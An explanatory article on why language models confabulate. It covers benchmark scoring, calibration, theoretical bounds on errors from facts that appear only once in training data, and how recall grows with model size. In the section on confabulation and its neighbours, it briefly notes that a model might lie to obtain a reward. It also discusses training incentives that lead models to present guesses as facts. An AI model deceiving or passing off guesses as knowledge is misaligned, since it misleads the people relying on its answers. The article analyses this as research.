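# Confabulation in Language Models: Model Size, Calibration, Retrieval and Checking

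## What confabulation is and how it is measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce false or unsupported statements in the same fluent, assured prose as true ones. This is called confabulation or, more commonly, hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from May 2025 in which three chatbots were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Kalai is the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", 2002. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005, and Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. All three titles are false, and so are the years, since Kalai finished in 2001. None of the systems had searched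 the web.

The answers were worded without any sign of doubt, and each title was plausible for a thesis in the field. Explicitly asking for caution did not help much. The same authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January, but the correct date is in autumn.

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could follow the text so far. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model. Post-training then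 turns the base model into an assistant through fine-tuning on example answers and through reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated answers more likely. A model's parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can state from its weights alone, without looking anything up. Its knowledge boundary separates the questions it can answer this way from those it cannot. The model generates an answer by the same procedure in both cases. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, a guide for researchers, describes this procedure as predicting plausible continuations, without retrieving verified facts.

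### Confabulation and its neighbours

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reserves "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, because false answers have several causes that call for different remedies. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with details that should make no difference, such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one run and incorrectly answer KRAS G12D on the next, under identical instructions. The wider definition covers any false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, whether or not the answer varies. Under both definitions, the central case is a model that lacks a fact and gives an answer anyway.

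A lie differs from a confabulation because the liar has a better answer and withholds it to deceive. Farquhar and colleagues allow that a model may do something like this to obtain a reward. Nothing suggests that this happened in the dissertation case, where the models more likely could not recall the title.

A misconception copied from training data has plenty of support, but that support is of poor quality. If thousands of web pages repeat a myth, a model trained on them will tend to repeat it too, and do so consistently.

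In a reasoning slip, the model has all the information it needs but still answers incorrectly. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials the model answered 2 or 3, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7.

The last related error is contradicting a supplied document. For example, a model might summarise a company's accounts and report revenue of 41 million when the accounts list 14 million. Researchers often call such errors intrinsic hallucinations, and use "extrinsic" for statements that conflict with the training data or the outside world. Kalai and colleagues classify the miscounted Ds as intrinsic because the question contains the word whose letters the model had to count.

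The boundaries between these categories are unclear. The letter counts varied from trial to trial much as the invented birthdays did, so variation alone does not prove that the model lacks a fact. A stable answer does not prove that the model learned it somewhere either, because one invented title may be far more probable than the others. Most tests avoid the problem by recording only whether each answer matches a reference answer, so their "hallucination" figures mix confabulations with slips and inherited myths.

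### The debate over the word

"Confabulation" comes from the Latin *fabula*, a story, and was a clinical term before it was used in computing. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a systematic review, traces the term to Korsakoff's descriptions of patients with amnesia, and says that in 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished a "confabulation of embarrassment", which covers a gap in memory. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, illustrates the symptom with Henry, a man with frontal brain damage. Henry correctly reports that he is married with four children, but says that he married four months ago, when he actually married 30 years ago. When someone asks how he can have four children after four months, he explains, falsely, that they are adopted. He is sincere, which is why clinicians sometimes speak of "honest lying", a phrase that *Comparing and Contrasting the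 Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* repeats in its review of such patients. Some of them act on their stories, for instance by setting off to catch a train to a job they held when young.

Some definitions require a confabulation to be false. Bortolotti prefers those that require only that it be ill-grounded, because a person without the relevant evidence may still be right by accident. Similarly, a model that picks a birthday at random will be right about once in 365 tries, and its correct answer has no better basis than the other 364. A test that compares answers with a key will still mark that answer correct. Published error rates count false answers, so they miss unsupported answers that happen to be true.

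Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue for applying the clinical term "confabulation" to language models instead of "hallucination". In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus. They say a language model has no senses, so the term misdescribes what happens and suggests a conscious observer. They concede that "confabulation" is less familiar and less vivid. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* limits the analogy to observable behaviour. Patients and models both fill gaps and produce coherent accounts, but the mechanisms have little in common. A language model, for example, has no memory of its own life that could be damaged as Henry's is.

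In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander proposes a rival description of confabulation as guessing. A pupil who does not know the answer to a multiple-choice question guesses rather than leave it blank, because a guess may earn a point, but would be too embarrassed to invent an essay on the history of the cotton gin that cites a made-up historian. Alexander argues that a model has the same incentive to guess, since its training rewards correct guesses and does not punish wrong ones, but lacks the embarrassment. He first planned to call the outputs lies but decided against it because the model has no better answer to hide, although he maintains that it knows how poor its guess is.

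Alexander's readers contested much of this in the discussion at Astral Codex Ten. One pointed out that pretraining does not grade single guesses. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is higher when it gave less probability to the token that actually followed, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. The objection is right about pretraining. The school analogy fits better with later stages, where developers choose between models using tests that give zero for both a blank and a wrong answer. Another reader distrusted the term "confabulation" as a rebranding that would make an old fault sound less bad.

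"Guess" fairly describes how the dissertation titles arose, but it leaves out that the model presented them to the user as facts. A guess labelled as a guess would not have misled the user. "Confabulation" covers both the guessing and the presentation as fact, so it is the more useful term, provided that readers don't assume the model is sincere in the way Henry was.

### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

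OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) distinguishes three outcomes for a question with a single right answer. The model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain, either by declining to answer or by admitting that it does not know. Most published scores report only correct answers, but a test of confabulation has to separate wrong answers from abstentions.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 drew the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question requires a short, exact answer, such as a date, a name or a number. The models work without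 search or other tools, so the test measures the knowledge stored in their parameters. The models are instructed that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

A second model then grades each reply, and here the scheme adds a fourth outcome, the partly correct answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that the model is not certain of the value counts as an abstention. Write *c* for the number of correct answers, *p* for partly correct, *i* for incorrect, *a* for abstentions, and *N* for the total. The three main measures are then:

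- accuracy = *c* / *N*
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *N*

Most of the confusion comes from the denominator of the second measure, the hallucination rate. The denominator includes only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so the rate describes what a model does when it does not know the answer, not the share of all its answers that are false. Multiplying the hallucination rate by one minus the accuracy gives the share of all questions answered wrongly.

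To see how far the two can diverge, suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions and no answer is partly correct.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 18 |
| Abstained | 8 | 42 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 12 of 20 = 60% | 18 of 60 = 30% |
| Net score | 68 | 22 |

Model A has twice the hallucination rate of model B but makes fewer errors, 12 against 18, because it can answer many more of the questions correctly. Of the answers A gives, 13% are false, compared with 31% for B. Someone asking similar questions would therefore get fewer false answers from A. Someone asking only questions that neither model can answer correctly would get fewer from B, which declines to answer 70% of them. The same pattern occurs in real models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports 79% accuracy and a net score of 67 for the leading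 model on the current version of the test, which implies that the model answers about 12% of questions wrongly and has a hallucination rate above one half.

Accuracy alone can also mislead, because it treats wrong answers and abstentions the same. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 24% and wrong on 75%, and almost never abstained. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but gave nearly three times as many false answers. OpenAI's article uses "rate of hallucination" for the share of all questions answered wrongly, 75% and 26%. The AA-Omniscience formula uses a different denominator and gives 99% and 33% for the same results, so hallucination rates are comparable only if they share a denominator.

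The net score combines knowledge and restraint in one number by letting each wrong answer cancel one right answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that this makes a guess worthwhile whenever it is more than 50% likely to be correct. That threshold is too low for the load limit of a lift and probably too high for a brainstorm. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 in the 2025 results. It would also have a perfect hallucination rate. No tested model came close to declining everything, and even the one that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

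The grading is also imperfect. The grader is instructed to mark "1.5" incorrect when the answer key gives a software version as "1.5.0", though few people would call that error a confabulation. It is also instructed to count a reply as an abstention if the reply contains an admission of ignorance followed by two candidate answers, one of them correct. The test's scope is further limited because its questions are in English and mostly come from English-language sources.

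The version in use since October 2026 has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis says it dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected others. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, so a change in a model's score between them may come from the questions.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence level for each answer gives more information than a yes-or-no decision to abstain. The model can state its confidence as a percentage in its reply, or researchers can compute a probability from its output. How useful the confidence level is depends on two separate properties.

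Calibration is how closely confidence matches results. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the standard example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Likewise, a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a model gives three correct answers, at 90%, 80% and 50% confidence, and two wrong ones, at 70% and 40%. The correct answer has higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer,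 all except the pair of 50% and 70%, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Farquhar and colleagues instead use uncertainty to predict error, which is equivalent.

A model can be well calibrated without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, assigns 60% confidence to every answer, and gets 60 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust, because every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one. Its AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5. Calibration also depends on the choice of questions. On a harder set, where the model is right only 30% of the time, the same constant 60% is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

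Suppose another model gives 90% confidence for each of its 60 correct answers and 80% for each of its 40 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1.0, but its calibration is poor because none of the answers at 80% is right. This fault is much easier to fix, because a user who notices the pattern can remove every error by keeping only the answers at 90%. No such rule works for the model that always gives 60%, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

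AA-Omniscience shows how readily a model abstains, but it measures neither property directly. Jackson and colleagues describe models with low hallucination rates as well calibrated, although their test does not require models to give a confidence score. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, requires a score with each answer, so its results can be used to check calibration in the strict sense.

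## Why training on true text still produces false statements

Cleaner training text would stop a model from copying myths, but it would do little about statements the model makes up, such as the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a good base model should produce false statements even if its training text contains only true ones. It also shows how to estimate the rate of these false statements from the training text.

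"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. People write sentences like this, so a good predictor of text should assign them some probability. After "tuna", it should give some probability to "sandwich" and some to "salad". Pretraining optimises the model for this kind of prediction, but people then use it to generate text. When it generates such sentences, nearly all of them will be false, because it has no information about who ate what.

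### The premises

Kalai and Vempala's proof concerns "factoids", which are plausible statements of an arbitrary kind, each either true or false. It rests on four premises:

- The training text contains only true statements. It is a random sample from one source that never changes, with at most one factoid per document.
- Plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths. A person has one birthday and 364 other dates that would look just as convincing.
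- The facts are arbitrary. Someone who has read all the training text still has no reason to think one unseen statement likelier to be true than another.
- The model is calibrated.

Calibration here means how often a model produces a statement, not the confidence it attaches to an answer. Statements that a calibrated model generates one time in a million also appear, on average, one time in a million in real text.

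The first premise is unrealistic, but it favours the model. Real training text contains errors, and a model trained on it should do worse. Under these premises, and with at least 99% probability, the share of generated factoids that are false is at least

singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (truths / falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

The singleton rate is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, and *n* is the number of training documents. With one true birthday for every 364 false ones, the third term equals 300/364, or 0.82, so the formula is useless for birthdays unless more than four fifths of them appear only once. It works better for claims about who ate which sandwich, where and on what day, because far more false combinations are possible. The proof covers only text that a model writes without a prompt, and it does not account for abstention.

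### From generating to classifying

Kalai, Vempala and colleagues later removed these restrictions with a different argument, which compares writing a valid text with judging whether a finished text is valid. The second task is a yes-or-no classification problem, a kind that learning theorists have studied for decades. A model that writes only valid texts has in effect solved this problem too, because it avoids every invalid text it could have written.

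To make the comparison exact, they define a test. Half of its items are samples of true training text, which count as valid. The other half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible ones. "There are 2 Ds in LADDER" would be a valid item, and "There is 1 G in CAT" an error. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. Let *E* be the number of plausible errors. If the model gives a text a probability above 1/*E*, its verdict counts as "valid", and otherwise as "invalid". Then

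*g* ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

- *g* is the share of the model's own output that consists of errors.
- *m* is the share of test items that the model misclassifies.
- *V* is the number of valid texts, so *V*/*E* is small when falsehoods far outnumber truths.
- *δ* measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/*E* threshold and the share of real text that does.

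The proof has two cases, one for each way to misclassify an item. In the first, the model gives an error a probability above 1/*E*. Each error makes up only 1/(2*E*) of the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it occurs there. In the second, the model gives a valid text a probability of 1/*E* or less. Suppose such texts make up 30% of real text, and therefore 15% of the test. A calibrated model must also draw 30% of its output from texts with probabilities of 1/*E* or less. Valid texts can't fill all of that 30%, because there are only *V* of them and each has a probability of at most 1/*E*, so errors must make up the rest. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

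Suppose, for example, that the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so every date is classified as "invalid". That is correct for every date except the true one, which makes up half of the test, so *m* is ½. No date is above the threshold, so the model and real text both give zero probability to dates above it, and *δ* is 0. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

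### Why a base model is roughly calibrated

The inequality holds for every model, but it forces errors only when *δ* is small. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability) over the training texts, so a model lowers its loss by giving high probability to text that occurs. Suppose 70% of a model's output lies above the threshold, compared with 60% of real text. Scaling down the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold, and raising the others to compensate, would then reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss under this rescaling is exactly *δ*. So if *δ* is not zero and the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, training has not reached a minimum.

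The same inequality would apply to any method that fits whole texts as well as next-token training does. Next-token training fits whole texts because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the common explanation that models confabulate because they write one token at a time and their earlier tokens can commit them to a false statement.

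Some evidence suggests that base models are calibrated in practice. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, where the base model's probabilities matched its results closely and the post-trained model's matched less well. They note that this is a different kind of calibration from the one in their proof. However, a small *δ* is a weak requirement, because a model that gave every possible text the same probability would have a *δ* of zero without having learned anything.

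### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts, then, a calibrated model errs on whatever its training text left out. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much that is, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. A statement is a singleton if its fact appears nowhere else in the training text. If we remove one statement at random, the chance that it is a singleton is the singleton rate. The removed statement is like a new one from the same source, so the singleton rate estimates the chance that the next statement will give a fact the training text lacks.

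Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound for questions that each have one arbitrary correct answer, where abstaining also counts as valid. With at least 99% probability,

*g* ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples, and *E* is now the number of wrong answers to each question. Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are about people whose birthdays appear only once. The singleton rate is then 20%. The second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points, since *E* is 364, and the third subtracts 1.5. A perfectly calibrated base model must therefore answer at least 18% of birthday questions wrongly. The same theorem shows that some calibrated model gets no more than about 20.1% wrong, so the bound is close to the best possible.

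The bound is much weaker on small samples. With one million birthday statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the guaranteed error rate drops to 7.7%.

The errors fall on people whom the training text never mentions. The singletons only indicate how common such people are, and a model may well remember a singleton's birthday from one obituary. The 18% figure is based on the assumption that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. Someone who asks only about film stars will get far fewer wrong dates, and someone who asks about neighbours will get more.

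### Models that escape the bound

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never confabulates, which is consistent with the inequality. If the training text always gives a date, all of this model's output lies above the threshold and none of the training text does, so *δ* equals 1 and the lower bound is negative. A model that only recites error-free training text makes no errors either. Kalai and colleagues add a slightly more useful example, a program that can look up the chemical symbol for gold in a question-and-answer database, work out 3 + 8 with a calculator, and abstain on everything else. They conclude that confabulation is inevitable only for base models. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but this makes it less calibrated in the sense used here. They attribute the guessing that remains after post-training mainly to tests that give no credit for abstaining.

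Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration does not solve the problem by itself. They keep Kalai and Vempala's premises about facts but drop the one about calibration. Their result depends instead on the model's innovation rate, which is how often it produces statements that are absent from its training text. If the model spreads its probability over many new statements, most of them are false, because falsehoods are so common. If it concentrates on a few, it has no way to pick the true ones. Either way, nearly all of its new statements are likely to be false, so under these premises a model can avoid all errors only by never saying anything new.

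This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. In the framework, a statement counts as true only if the source of the training text could have produced it, so a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it said something true that is not in Wikipedia. Das and Srivastava also tested the link between innovation and error on simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and the two rates rose together. But their judges decided only whether each output could pass as a review, which tests fluency more than truth. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

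*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the bound more directly. Miao and Kearns trained bigram models, which predict each item from only the previous one, on film facts listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They set the singleton rate by repeating some facts more than others. As the rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so the error rate could stay far below the singleton rate without violating the bound.

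They then deliberately miscalibrated models. They fine-tuned T5-small, a small, older language model, on invented biographies with a singleton rate of about 28%, and for the last third of training they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. False statements fell by roughly 40%, probably because the model became more likely to state facts it had learned well. However, its recall of facts on request stopped improving, while a normally trained model's recall kept improving slowly.

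In GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition instead increased false statements. Only early repetition reduced them, by 8–10%. This is consistent with the theory, which sets a minimum error rate for calibrated models but doesn't imply that miscalibrated ones will make fewer errors.

### Facts that escape the bound

The bound applies only to arbitrary facts. A model can learn the rule for comparing numbers, so it doesn't need to have seen the statement that 572 is less than 120,523 to know that it is true. Spelling and grammar also follow patterns, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and Vempala even exclude the lunches of people who eat the same thing in the same place every day, since a model could learn the habit and guess correctly.

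The singleton bound also doesn't imply errors on facts that appear often in the training text. Country capitals have a singleton rate of practically zero, and models seldom get them wrong. The bound can't explain invented references, which are among the best-known confabulations, because books and articles should also have a low singleton rate. Authors list them on CVs and web pages, and libraries and indexes list them again. The bound may not explain the false titles for Kalai's dissertation either, since a thesis usually appears in several places.

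Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may cause the errors in such cases. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would, and its parameters have to hold much other information. The classification argument also applies here, because a poor model misclassifies many test items whatever the reason. Their simplest example is a trigram model, which chooses each word based on the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". At the gap, its only input is "out of", so it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

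The miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK have a similar cause. The model receives the word as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide its letters. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, spells the word out and counts correctly. They also list as sources of error unusual questions, such as whether a pound of feathers is lighter than a pound of lead, and problems that no computer can solve in reasonable time, such as breaking strong encryption. These errors need different remedies from wrong answers about birthdays missing from the training text. A better model would count the letters correctly but still could not supply a date it had never seen.

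### What more training text changes

More text turns some singletons into repeated facts, but it also introduces new people, many of whom appear only once. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of the entities appear exactly once, however large the dataset becomes. Names and words often follow this pattern, with a few very common items and many rare ones.

The bound can still fall as the corpus grows, because the singleton rate divides by the number of statements, not the number of people. Suppose a new corpus has ten times as many statements as the old one and names six times as many people, with the same fraction of them appearing once. The number of people mentioned only once also grows sixfold, so the singleton rate falls from 20% to 12%. More text helps in this case, but slowly.

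Developers usually remove duplicate documents from training text, which can leave only one copy of a fact. This raises the singleton count without removing any facts, so an estimate based on the cleaned text may overstate how many facts are missing.

Some facts never appear in any text. According to OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, accuracy will never reach 100%, regardless of model size or search, because some questions have no available answer. A model can only abstain or guess on those questions. For other questions, the theory assumes that a fact is available once the text contains it, but a real model also has to retain the fact, and its ability to do so depends partly on its size.

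### The impossibility theorems

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a more sweeping conclusion by a different kind of proof. They define hallucination as any failure to reproduce the output of a "ground truth" function, which assigns one correct answer to every possible question. They then construct a ground truth function that every model on a list fails to reproduce. Its correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, its correct answer to the second question differs from the second model's answer, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong infinitely often.

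The proof is sound, but the "truth" in it is constructed only to contradict the models. It shows that no single model can be right in every conceivable world, which is no reason to expect errors about birthdays or capitals in the actual one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not explain errors on problems within a model's computing ability, and that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering. The theorem also does not apply to a model that can consult outside sources.

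They do identify some real tasks that current models must fail. One, which few users request, is listing every string of a given length in a two-letter alphabet. At length 30 there are already more than a billion strings, and the list soon becomes too long for any model whose running time increases only moderately with the length of the question.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) accepts the theorem but disputes its practical importance. An infinite set of questions can still be extremely unlikely to come up. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but a chatbot that failed on all of them would affect almost nobody. The paper proves that a suitable algorithm with enough good training data can bring the probability of an error as close to zero as desired.

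That condition is hard to meet because the proof assumes nothing about patterns in the truth, so the training data must in effect cover almost every question users are likely to ask. A singleton rate of 20% means about a fifth of new facts from the same source are missing from the training text. Such gaps are a far more ordinary explanation for an invented birthday than any limit on what computers can do.

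## How recall of facts grows with model size

Larger models can be expected to confabulate less because confabulation happens where recall fails, and models with more parameters recall more facts. Suppose a model can answer 40 of 100 questions and makes up answers to half of the rest. It gives 30 false answers. A larger model that can answer 80 of the questions, and also makes up answers to half of the rest, gives 10. This example assumes that both models guess equally often when they can't recall the answer, which may not be true of real models.

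"Size" here means the number of parameters. Developers usually also train larger models on more text and with more computing power, so comparing two commercial models rarely isolates the effect of parameter count.

### Rare facts in early models

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how recall of a fact depends on how often related text appears in the training data. For each trivia question, the study counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence if the question is where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with few such documents, so those questions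 were not harder in themselves.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch. The retrained model was much less accurate than the original on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. Both models did badly on questions that had only a few to begin with.

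Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose by only a roughly constant amount each time the number of parameters grew tenfold. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match human accuracy, although the paper's introduction puts the figure at 10<sup>15</sup>. These figures differ by at least a factor of a thousand, so the forecast is unreliable.

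Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) were more pessimistic in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They wrote 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and used Wikipedia page views to measure how popular each subject was. Larger models did better mainly on the popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, since a person's name often suggests their nationality. Mallen and colleagues predicted that models of any practical size would still do poorly on rare facts.

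### How much a model can store

One possible explanation for these results is that the models had run out of capacity to store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity by training models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how many bits of information the text contained. A birthday that is equally likely to be any of 365 dates carries about 8.5 bits. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the contents of English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

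Capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the models stored 20 times less useful information at 100 appearances per fact, but only 1.3 times less at 1,000. Starting every useful passage with a marker, much as a web page might start with its domain name, reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one.

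A newer paper, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026), supports the two-bit figure but complicates its interpretation. The researchers searched for the smallest model that could memorise a given set of random facts perfectly. Counting every parameter, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all but the smallest sets. Many of these parameters were in the embedding table, which stores a vector for each token. The number of parameters outside the table grew far more slowly than the number of facts, so the number of facts per parameter outside the table rose as the model grew. The largest set had only 49,920 facts, and the table then held 99% of all parameters because every entity had its own token. Commercial models have a fixed vocabulary, so this result may not carry over to them.

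Even at 1 bit per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would have more than enough capacity to store the birthdays and book titles that people ask about. The more likely obstacle is that few of these facts appear in the training text 1,000 times, and many appear only once.

### A formula for size and rarity

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined size and rarity in a single formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The scholarly index OpenAlex has 8.6 million works on the largest topic, energy, and 32 on the smallest, preventing school dropout in rural areas. The models produced 8,913 references. References suit this test because models often invent them and a program can check each part against public records.

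A service called SourceVerify searched for each reference in OpenAlex, Google Scholar, Google Books and registries of document identifiers, then compared its title, identifier, authors, year and venue with those of the closest match. A matching field counts as +1, a contradicted field as −1 and an unconfirmed field as 0, with partial credit for abbreviations and incomplete matches. The authenticity score is a weighted average of these values, with negative averages set to zero. The title and identifier have weights of 0.25 each, the authors 0.20, and the year and venue 0.15 each. The calculation omits fields missing from the reference. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and venue, the wrong year and no identifier scores (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.60.

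In the second stage, another language model, Kimi K2, scored the reference's relevance to the topic as 1 (relevant), 0.5 (partly relevant) or 0 (irrelevant). The final quality score was authenticity multiplied by relevance.

Four people checked 288 of the references by hand and agreed with SourceVerify on 94.4% of their ratings. In all 17 disagreements, SourceVerify had failed to confirm a real paper whose reference contained at least one error. It never accepted an invented paper as real. The lead author is a co-founder of SourceVerify, so the agreement figures exclude his ratings.

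To fit the formula, Smith and colleagues used 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters from four families: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. All are dense models, which use every parameter for every token. The result was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

- *P* is the number of parameters in billions. (A raw count would put every score close to 1.)
- *S* is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a stand-in for how much the training text says about it.
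- σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 papers, the first term is 1.48 × 1.85 = 2.73 and the second is 0.46 × 4 = 1.84. The total is −0.62, and σ(−0.62) is about 0.35. The table gives the same calculation for three model sizes, and the number of papers a topic would need for a score of 0.5.

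| Parameters | Quality on a topic with 10,000 papers | Papers needed for a quality of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.12 | about 240 million |
| 70 billion | 0.35 | about 220,000 |
| 405 billion | 0.62 | about 800 |

Every topic in the study has far fewer than 240 million papers, so according to the formula an 8-billion-parameter model would not reach 0.5 on any topic.

Ten times the parameters adds 1.48 to the total inside the brackets, whereas ten times the literature adds 0.46. Matching a tenfold increase in parameters would therefore take 10<sup>1.48/0.46</sup>, or about 1,650, times as many papers. A larger literature mostly adds new papers to remember, and its size is a weaker indicator of how often the training text repeats any one of them, so this doesn't mean that repeating a fact has little value.

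Citation counts come closer to measuring repetition, because each citation usually repeats a paper's authors, year and title. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations. The median was 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model recalled less famous work.

### Signal and interference

Smith and colleagues explain the formula by how a network stores facts. A network can represent a fact as a direction in a space with many dimensions. It has to store far more facts than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Researchers call this superposition. Because the directions overlap, reading out one fact also picks up a little of many others, and this interference can obscure the right answer.

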